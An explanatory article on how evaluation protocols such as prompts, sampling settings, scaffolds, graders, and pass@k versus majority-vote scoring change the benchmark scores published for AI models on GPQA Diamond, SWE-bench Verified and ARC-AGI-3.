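# How evaluation protocols change the benchmark scores reported for AI models

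## GPQA, SWE-bench Verified and the parts of a test run

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on the tasks and publish the percentage it solved, which readers compare with other models' scores. Published scores nearly always come with the benchmark's name, but often without other details of the test run, such as the wording of the instructions, the number of tries, the software around the model, and the rule used to score its output. These details are part of the evaluation protocol, which is everything about how a benchmark is run and scored except the model itself.

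Evaluation protocols can change a score substantially. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, when it released a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, ran the same model on the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because publishers of scores often omit the prompt and other settings they used. Epoch now finds that developers' GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs, but discrepancies persist on programming benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where a test run has many more parts that can vary.

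### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. "Google-proof" means that a search engine gives little help. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a public leaderboard, skilled people from outside the field fail the questions even with more than half an hour of unrestricted web access. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* recalls that several experts reviewed each question, and that experts also tried one another's questions, which showed that the chemistry was really hard for physicists.

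The GPQA scores that developers publish today generally come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, each worth about half a percentage point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes these as questions that experts in the field get right and most non-experts get wrong. Every question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores about 25%.

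Sources disagree about which human scores belong to which version of GPQA. Steel.dev reports that, on GPQA as a whole, experts with a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% with identified mistakes discounted, and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. *All evaluations*, the overview page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the 65% and 34% for the Diamond subset instead. Steel.dev's attribution is more plausible, because experts should score higher on Diamond if its makers favoured questions that experts had answered correctly. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* test does list a higher expert baseline, 69.7%, beside its Diamond results. A model said to "beat the experts" on GPQA may therefore have beaten 65%, 69.7% or 74%, depending on who made the comparison.

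### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair real software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store each project's code in a repository. Users report faults and make requests in "issues", and a programmer with a fix submits it as a "pull request", which contains the changed code and often some new tests. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built the original SWE-bench in 2023 by pairing issues from 12 open-source Python repositories with the pull requests that resolved them.

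Many of those tasks were unfair. Some issues were too vague to act on, and some tests rejected correct solutions. One test required a warning message whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with SWE-bench's creators to filter out such tasks. OpenAI recruited 93 software developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how far its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or higher on either scale, or if it had another major defect. This removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI conceded that the filter was probably "overzealous". From the roughly 540 remaining tasks, the company kept as many of the longer ones as it could and chose the rest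 at random to reach 500.

Changing the task set alone had a large effect. With the best publicly available agent software, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the Verified subset. Part of that rise could reflect easier tasks, so OpenAI also compared scores within each band of difficulty. Scores rose within the bands too, which is better explained by removing impossible tasks than by removing hard ones.

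SWE-bench Verified mostly tests fairly small repairs. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the annotators expected an experienced engineer to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. Nearly half of the issues come from one repository, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain also estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are still faulty despite the screening.

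### The best scores in late 2026

Both benchmarks are close to saturated. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 96.0% for that model on GPQA Diamond, and Anthropic's June system card reports 94.1% for Claude Mythos 5. The gap is fewer than four questions, and the two companies measured differently. OpenAI published the highest score across settings for reasoning effort, which control how long a model thinks before it answers. Anthropic used the highest effort setting and averaged five trials. Independent scores fall in the same narrow range. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking, last updated on September 1, puts Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20%. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 94.6%, about one question lower.

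On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Fable 5, again averaged over five trials at maximum effort. The two models have the same weights, the learned numbers that define a model. Fable 5 adds safeguards that route certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and its published scores include Opus 4.8's answers to those requests.

Few scores for later models are available to compare with these numbers, because developers are dropping the tests. OpenAI's coding results for GPT-6 Astra omit SWE-bench Verified, and Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 4 omits both benchmarks. Anthropic calls GPQA Diamond saturated and plans to stop reporting it, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". Both benchmarks are still useful for studying protocols because many organisations have run them in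 many documented ways.

### One GPQA question, from prompt to score

The UK AI Security Institute prints a sample question from GPQA. It concerns two energy levels that a physicist wants to tell apart, and it offers four possible energy differences, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. An evaluator who wants a model to answer it must first write a prompt, the text that goes to the model. The question and its options are fixed. The instructions around them are not, and neither is the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the question. Epoch AI compared the prompts and settings in four public code libraries for running benchmarks:

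| Library | Instruction to reason | Required form of answer | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | think step by step | none | none | 0.0 for models reached over the internet |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | think step by step | last line reads "Answer:" and a letter | varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | none | one of the letters A to D | none | 1.0 |
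| openbench (Groq) | none | last line reads "Answer:" and a letter | a one-line description of the model as a helpful assistant | 0.5 |

The last column covers sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and higher values give less likely tokens a better chance. The top_p and top_k settings restrict the draw to the most probable tokens. Because of sampling, a model can answer the energy-level question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, even when nothing has changed.

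A template doesn't show every choice an evaluator makes. One is whether to include a few solved examples in the prompt. Epoch includes none and has the model write out its reasoning before the answer, which is called zero-shot chain of thought. Some evaluators also control the order of the four options. In Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* protocol, a program shuffles the options using a calculation on the question's text, so the order looks random but stays the same in every run.

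The evaluator then sends the prompt to the model, usually through an API, which lets one program call another over the internet. Many companies offer API access to openly available models, and their services differ. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs room for more than 32,000 tokens to perform at its best on GPQA Diamond, and some providers allow less. The evaluator also sets the reasoning effort and decides what happens when no usable reply comes back. When Epoch compared providers, it retried each failed request up to three times before counting it as a wrong answer. In its regular published runs, it normally resolves all errors before reporting a score. Evaluators also handle refusals differently. Some evaluators of Claude Fable 5 let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, while others scored refusals as failures. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes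 a significant drop in the model's standing when refusals count as failures.

Once the model has reached the right energy difference, a grader has to recognise the answer as correct. For GPQA, the grader is typically a short program that searches the reply for a pattern such as "Answer: B" and compares the letter with the key. Epoch's grader gives no points for a reply in any other form, even if the physics is right. As a result, two older models, Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, ten percentage points below random guessing.

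The energy-level question is scored 1 or 0, and the score for the run is the average over all the questions. The UK AI Security Institute ran the 198 questions once per model and reported a standard error, a measure of the uncertainty from chance, of between 1.8 and 3.4 points. Liquid AI asks the model each question five times, for a total of 990 replies, and Epoch runs most models 16 times. All of these are versions of pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with one attempt each, often averaged over several full runs. Unless otherwise noted, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* also reports pass@1 scores with default sampling, averaging several trials on the smaller benchmarks.

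### One SWE-bench task, from issue to score

One of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code refers to a variable before assigning it a value. The report includes the few lines of code needed to reproduce the crash. In Epoch's set-up, a run on this task would go as follows.

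The model receives a prompt with the text of the issue, a description of the repository, the available tools and the number of tokens it may use. The prompt also forbids changes to the tests. The model needs more than one reply because it has to find the faulty function among many files before it can fix anything. It therefore works as an agent, taking an action, reading the result and deciding on the next action. The software that runs this cycle is called the scaffold, or the harness in many sources. Epoch's scaffold is a simple loop with one tool for typing commands and two for editing files. The model might search the code for `kernS`, open the file, run the failing example and change a line. After every step, the scaffold returns the output and a reminder of how many tokens are left.

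The SWE-bench maintainers keep a full leaderboard open to any system, including ones that make several attempts and review them. They also offer a "bash-only" comparison, in which every model works in the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line. Version 1 of the scaffold extracted commands from the model's text and set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. Version 2 receives commands through a tool-calling interface and does not set the temperature. The maintainers warn that scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

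Epoch gives the agent a container, a sealed-off software environment with its own copy of sympy and the programs sympy requires. The container has no network access, and Epoch deletes the part of the project's recorded history that postdates the issue because it contains the human solution. Epoch caps the run at 2 million tokens of newly processed text and 20 million tokens of text that the model rereads. A model that exceeds either limit must submit its work as it stands, though Epoch has rarely seen this except when a model got stuck in a loop.

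When the agent has finished, the grader runs the altered code against two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. For this task, the test in this group checks that `kernS` turns `(2*x)/(x-1)` into the right mathematical expression. The tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, and are there to catch new bugs elsewhere in the code. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks another function scores 0.

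Epoch averages that mark over 484 tasks, leaving out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines. Anthropic's recent scores cover all 500.

An evaluator of either benchmark therefore has to settle the following points, in one way or another:

- the task set: which tasks count, and in which version
- the prompt: instructions, system message, solved examples, order of options
- the sampling settings: temperature, top_p and top_k
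- the inference compute: reasoning effort, and limits on tokens, steps or time
- the scaffold and tools: what the model can do besides write text, and what software runs the cycle
- the environment: the machine, the installed software, access to the network
- the access to the model: which provider and interface, and what happens after an error or a refusal
- the attempts: how many answers the model gives to each task, and which of them counts
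- the grader: the program, test suite, model or person that decides what is correct
- the reporting: one run or an average of several, one fixed setting or the best of many

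## The same setup for every model, or the best setup for each: the main views

Evaluators choose different setups because they want to learn different things from a score. Some want to compare models, so they give every model the same prompt, tools and limits. Others want to know how well a model works in practice, so they give each one the setup its developer designed for it. A third group treats the model as one part of a system and scores the whole system. For question-and-answer tests such as GPQA, one can reasonably argue that the choice hardly matters.

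The clearest test of these positions came in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. Its makers ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two setups, and the model scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

### Hold the setup fixed

The argument for a fixed setup is that, as in any controlled experiment, a gap between two models' scores then comes only from the models or from chance. If the setups differ too, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from the setups.

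The bash-only comparison on SWE-bench Verified runs every model in the same scaffold, which the SWE-bench maintainers avoid tuning for higher scores. They change it only to make general software fixes and clarify the prompt. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing", or repeatedly adjusting the setup to raise the score. The resulting setup may suit the quirks of one test, and the score may be a poor guide to the model's ability elsewhere.

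ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes ARC-AGI-3, has a further reason. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its benchmark therefore uses games that the player has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes turn-based environments without instructions, in which the player has to explore, infer the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan a sequence of actions. People can solve all of them. A scaffold that came with advice on such games would do part of the model's work for it.

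According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted scaffold scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score evidently depended largely on strategies in the scaffold that didn't transfer to the new game. This is good evidence against scaffolds that contain strategies, but much weaker evidence against a scaffold that only helps a model remember what it has done.

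ARC Prize also wants to compare models with people. Under its testing policy, it aims to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. By default, models get no additional tools such as code execution. But "the same procedure" is hard to define, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and whether a model can do so depends on the scaffold.

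### Give each model its own setup

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes the fullest case for the opposing view, that each model should be tested in its best setup. It argues that developers train a model to work with particular software around it. OpenAI's models, for instance, learn to carry out long tasks with access to their earlier reasoning, and they keep that access in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a generic scaffold removes it, the score measures the model under a handicap that most users never encounter.

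On this view, using the same scaffold for every model can still be unfair, because the scaffold may lack a feature that one company's models rely on and another's don't need. OpenAI proposes testing with the settings that best match real use. It adds that it had been surprised by low scores on a public benchmark before, and that the cause was again a generic scaffold that dropped the model's reasoning.

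The argument is strongest when the purpose is to assess risk. If a developer tests whether a model could break into a company's network using a poor setup, the model might lose track of its plan halfway through, and the developer might wrongly conclude that it is harmless. An attacker could turn on the recommended settings or build a better setup. A risk assessment therefore needs an estimate of the most a model can do, which requires elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance. Epoch AI similarly considers a standardised scaffold usually enough for comparing models on agentic benchmarks, but thinks that assessing the frontier of capability requires leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

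However, elicitation has no clear stopping point, because a test result shows only that a model can do at least this much, and someone may publish a better scaffold the following month. It also matters who does the eliciting, since developers know their own models best but profit from high scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. To outsiders, this can look the same as a sincere search for the best setup. To tell the two apart, readers would need to know what the developer tried and whether the competing models got the same effort.

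### Score the whole system

Some evaluators prefer to report an agent's score as the joint result of a model, a scaffold and a budget. A language model can't edit a file or make a move in a game without a scaffold, so any score on SWE-bench Verified or ARC-AGI-3 reflects more than the model. The two previous positions both treat the score as a property of the model, which a good setup reveals and a bad one distorts, and this is doubtful for agents.

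The full SWE-bench leaderboard compares systems, each made up of a model and an agent. Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index also lists both, and TNW reports its result for GPT-6 Astra as 67 "in Codex". ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task. Lines connect results for the same model at different levels of reasoning, so readers can see how much more a higher score costs.

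Some of the best evidence for this view comes from systems built around modest models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's 2026 contest, which allowed no internet access and only limited hardware and time. The entry used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Frieder removed parts of the model and stored its weights at low precision so that it could run on a single graphics card alongside several agent sessions. Each agent tested its guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions. It saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which remained available when the conversation outgrew the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The system as a whole, rather than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next alone, scored 75.56 on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Frieder credits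 the result to many complementary choices in design, inference and training, rather than to any single component.

Changing the scaffold can raise a leading model's score just as much. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues present Schema, a scaffold that has the model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's own scaffold. Some of the rise may come from second tries, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Their top score, 98.98%, combined two models, with Claude Opus 4.8 used for the first run and Claude Fable 5 for the reruns.

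Scores like these are hard to use for anything except choosing a system. A customer who pays for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't get Schema with it. A programmer choosing a model for their own software learns little from two scores if the scaffolds also differed. ARC Prize's objection also applies, because the idea of playing like a physicist came from Schema's designers, and a generally intelligent model ought to think of it unaided.

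### Ignore the differences on simple benchmarks

All of this concerns agents. GPQA requires only one reply to each question, with no tools and no long history. The evaluator still has choices to make, but bad ones can do less harm. A clumsy prompt affects a single reply, while a bad scaffold can cause an agent to make mistakes at every step of a long task.

Epoch AI finds that the prompt now typically has little effect on reasoning models' scores on simple benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, though it mattered more for older models. It also finds that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match independent runs. If these findings hold, readers can largely trust published GPQA Diamond scores and be more skeptical of scores on agentic benchmarks.

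That is reasonable advice for comparing a model that scores 60% with one that scores 80%. It works less well at the top of the ranking, where fewer than four questions separate the leading models and a small effect can reverse their order. It also holds only if the company hosting the model serves a properly working copy.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the two memory settings

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours and chooses from a set of legal actions, each of which produces a new grid. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions the player takes to complete each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A player scores 100% by completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.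 OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Anyone can play the public games, but ARC Prize takes its official scores from a "semi-private" set, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests.

At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5% on the semi-private games. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. ARC Prize attributed that lead to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

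OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The company's researchers looked through the model's attempts and noticed that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress. They traced much of the trouble to the way ARC Prize's scaffold handled memory.

The first cause was that ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action. A reasoning model writes out this private text before it acts. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

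The scaffold also deleted the moves themselves, starting with the oldest messages, when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which OpenAI calls rolling truncation. Even at one character per cell, a grid takes up 4,096 characters, so the model could never see more than about 42 grids at once. A clue from the tenth move would have been gone by the sixtieth unless the model had repeated it in a later note.

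OpenAI reran the public games through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, with two settings turned on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thoughts in the conversation. Compaction, which replaces rolling truncation, summarises the conversation when it grows too long, and the model continues from the summary. Neither setting contains any information about the games.

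With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. It solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The combined result doesn't show how much each setting contributed.

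News coverage compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% and put OpenAI ahead. But Opus 5 had played in ARC Prize's scaffold, and the record it replaced came from the semi-private games, while OpenAI's figure came from the public ones. The choice of games alone can change a score. In ARC Prize's scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, even though ARC Prize considers the public games harder.

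François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that he ruled out scaffolds built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He considered general-purpose settings acceptable if the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its API users. He granted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but was willing to accept it if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

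The Decoder reads this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It was also unclear whether the original comparison had been fair on its own terms, because ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the "same" setup had favoured Anthropic.

### GPT-6 Astra in both setups

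When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways. ARC Prize calls its scaffolds harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published the following scores and costs for the semi-private games (the last column, in percentage points, follows from the scores):

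| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

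Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none in the adapter, where all six scores lie within 3.2 points. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that effort may matter less in the adapter because the model can use conclusions it remembers instead of having to work out the game again on each turn.

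Some details of the table may be due to chance, because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. These include the adapter's higher score at high effort than at max, and the dip at low effort in the Standard harness. Chance is a much less likely explanation for differences of 36 to 80 points in the same direction at all six effort levels.

The adapter produced better scores for less money, and even the most expensive adapter run cost less than the cheapest Standard run. Among the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. All twelve runs cost more than $10,000, the limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. Enforcing that limit would have changed the results in the table by an unknown amount.

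OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated, and its launch announcement used the adapter score of 99.9%, ARC Prize's result at high effort. According to TNW, an earlier draft for journalists gave 98.6%, the result at max effort. Many readers then saw the 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement. The nearest earlier result to compare with the adapter score is OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comes from the public games.

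ARC Prize replied that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize decided to publish both results from then on, with clear labels.

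This is a sensible settlement, though it leaves open what the Standard score measures. In that harness, the model has to learn an unfamiliar game and also decide what to write down for later. Both abilities are useful, but a model that is excellent at the first and mediocre at the second will get a middling score, and readers can't tell why from the score alone. The adapter results suggest that Astra was such a model. It could learn the games, and with the adapter at max effort it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

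ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness in which the model could write and run code. Astra built its own software for individual games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize, the organisation that argues most firmly for a fixed setup, now publishes a score in that setup, a score in the provider's setup, and observations of the model working with its tools.

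### How the choice of setup changes the ranking

The gap persisted in the next generation of models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these results for ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | none given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads the Standard ranking, 31 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. When each model is ranked by its highest available score instead, GPT-6.2 Astra comes first, Gemini second and Fable last, 16 points behind Gemini.

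This second ranking is unsound because it compares Fable without an adapter to two models with one. Faisal reports no adapted result for Fable, so its place in a proper adapter ranking is unknown. With an adapter, Fable might also reach nearly 100%, or it might gain less than the others if it already manages its notes well, which could be why it leads in the Standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, and Fable 5.2 has the best score in the common setup, but neither result shows which model is better at the games.

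A setup that brings out the best in every model can also narrow the differences between their scores until the benchmark is useless for telling them apart. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points in the Standard harness but by only 2.5 points with adapters. It improved on GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in the Standard harness but by only 0.1 points with the adapter, where there was no room left to improve.

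Scores from whole systems are even harder to compare. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, but the contest used a separate, private set of games.

### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about what the scores are for, and no experiment will settle that part. A buyer, a safety evaluator and a researcher comparing models can each reasonably want a different number. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

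One question is how many answers a model may generate for each problem. If a model answers a problem 64 times and submits its most frequent answer, an advocate of fixed setups will want every model to have the same allowance, while an advocate of whole systems will want the cost reported. How much this matters depends on how many points the extra answers add. The same applies to longer thinking and to programs that pick the best of many candidate answers.

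Better scaffolds raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 more for some models than for others. When gains are unequal, a fixed setup can rank models incorrectly, whereas equal gains would only make it understate all their scores. SWE-bench Verified is a good place to look for the same pattern because many models have been tested on it with several scaffolds.

The claim that simple benchmarks are safe depends on whether prompts, hosting companies and settings change a GPQA score more than chance does. Even when evaluators agree on a fixed setup, their scores for the same model, prompt and scaffold can differ because they left out different tasks, used different machines or accepted different answers as correct.

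## One attempt, many attempts and majority votes

Suppose the correct answer to a GPQA question is C, and a model asked five times answers B, B, C, B and A. Counting only the first answer gives a score of 0. Averaging all five gives 0.2, checking whether any of them is correct gives 1, and grading the most frequent answer, B, gives 0. If the correct answer were B, the same four rules would give 1, 0.6, 1 and 1.

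Evaluators use all of these rules and often report the results under the same benchmark name. The possible gap between these results follows mostly from arithmetic.

### The formulas

If each attempt at a question has probability p of being correct, independently of the others, then pass@1 on that question is p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. All-k-correct, the chance that every attempt succeeds, is pᵏ. A benchmark score is the average of one of these quantities over all the questions.

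The majority vote can't be worked out from p alone, because it also matters how the wrong answers are distributed. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, define the winner as the answer a with the largest value of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a). The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if attempt i gave the answer a and 0 if it didn't, so the sum just counts votes. With only two possible answers and an odd number of votes, the correct one wins with probability

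Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of k. With four options, the correct answer can win with well under half the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more. "Majority vote" is therefore a slight misnomer, but the name has stuck, along with the labels cons@k (for consensus) and maj@k.

Pass@k and all-k-correct suit different uses of a model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) point out that pass@k is the score a model would get if an oracle that knew the tests picked its best attempt. A programmer with a good test suite has something close to such an oracle, but a student with a physics question doesn't. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced all-k-correct, which they wrote as pass^k, in *τ-bench*. They intended it for jobs like customer service,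 where an agent is not much use if it handles a refund properly one day and gets the same request wrong the next.

### Estimating pass@k

Evaluators have to estimate p from a limited number of attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c of them are correct, the estimate of pass@1 is c/n. Pass@k is harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

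One method is to generate exactly k answers and check whether any of them passes. This is right on average but very noisy, because each problem yields only a yes or a no. Another is to use the estimate c/n to calculate 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, but Chen and colleagues showed that this consistently underestimates pass@k. For a problem with p = 0.3, the true pass@5 is 83%, but with ten attempts the second method gives an average of only 76%. It is too low because it is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the ten with replacement, so the same failed attempt can be drawn more than once, which lowers the chance of drawing a success.

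Their estimator draws without replacement:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The denominator is the number of possible groups of k attempts from the n, and the numerator is the number of those groups that contain only failures. If three of ten attempts are correct, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. That is higher than 83% because three correct attempts is only one of the results that the ten could have produced. Averaged over all of them, the estimate is exactly 83%. Yao and colleagues estimate all-k-correct in the same way, as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups that contain only successes.

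Chen and colleagues generated 200 answers per problem and calculated pass@k for k up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. Much of a gain like this comes from problems that the model almost never solves. On one example printed in the paper, the model had a 0.5% chance of passing with a single attempt, which works out to a 39% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. The best temperature also depended on k. For one mid-sized version of the model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more random sampling produces more varied answers and only one of them has to work. Pass@1 and pass@100 scores for the same model may therefore come from different sampling settings.

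### Averaging many runs is different from voting

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports the average, which estimates a model's accuracy in a single attempt. A developer could instead take 16 answers to each question and grade only the most frequent one. That score would measure the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 attempts.

Averaging several runs makes the estimate of pass@1 more precise without changing the expected score. An average of 16 runs can therefore be fairly compared with a single run, although the single run has a larger error. The number of attempts behind a pass@1 score varies a lot. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the evaluators of StarCoder, a code-writing model, used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models reached through an API. Unlike averaging, a majority vote changes the expected score, usually raising it.

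Wang and colleagues sampled 40 answers per question, took the most frequent, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. The score of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, which is multiple-choice. The baseline was a single answer in which the model always took the likeliest next token, so the gains reflect the switch to random sampling as well as the voting. Wang and colleagues suggested that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. Voting can't help if the model never finds the correct answer. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, their smallest model scored 0% both with and without voting.

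Wang and colleagues also noted that a vote requires answers from a fixed set, so that a program can identify matching answers. GPQA's four answer letters work well for this. On SWE-bench Verified, two good repairs of the same bug can differ in every line, so counting identical patches would be pointless. A system that writes several patches has to choose between them some other way, for example by running tests or using a scoring model.

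### Three questions worked through

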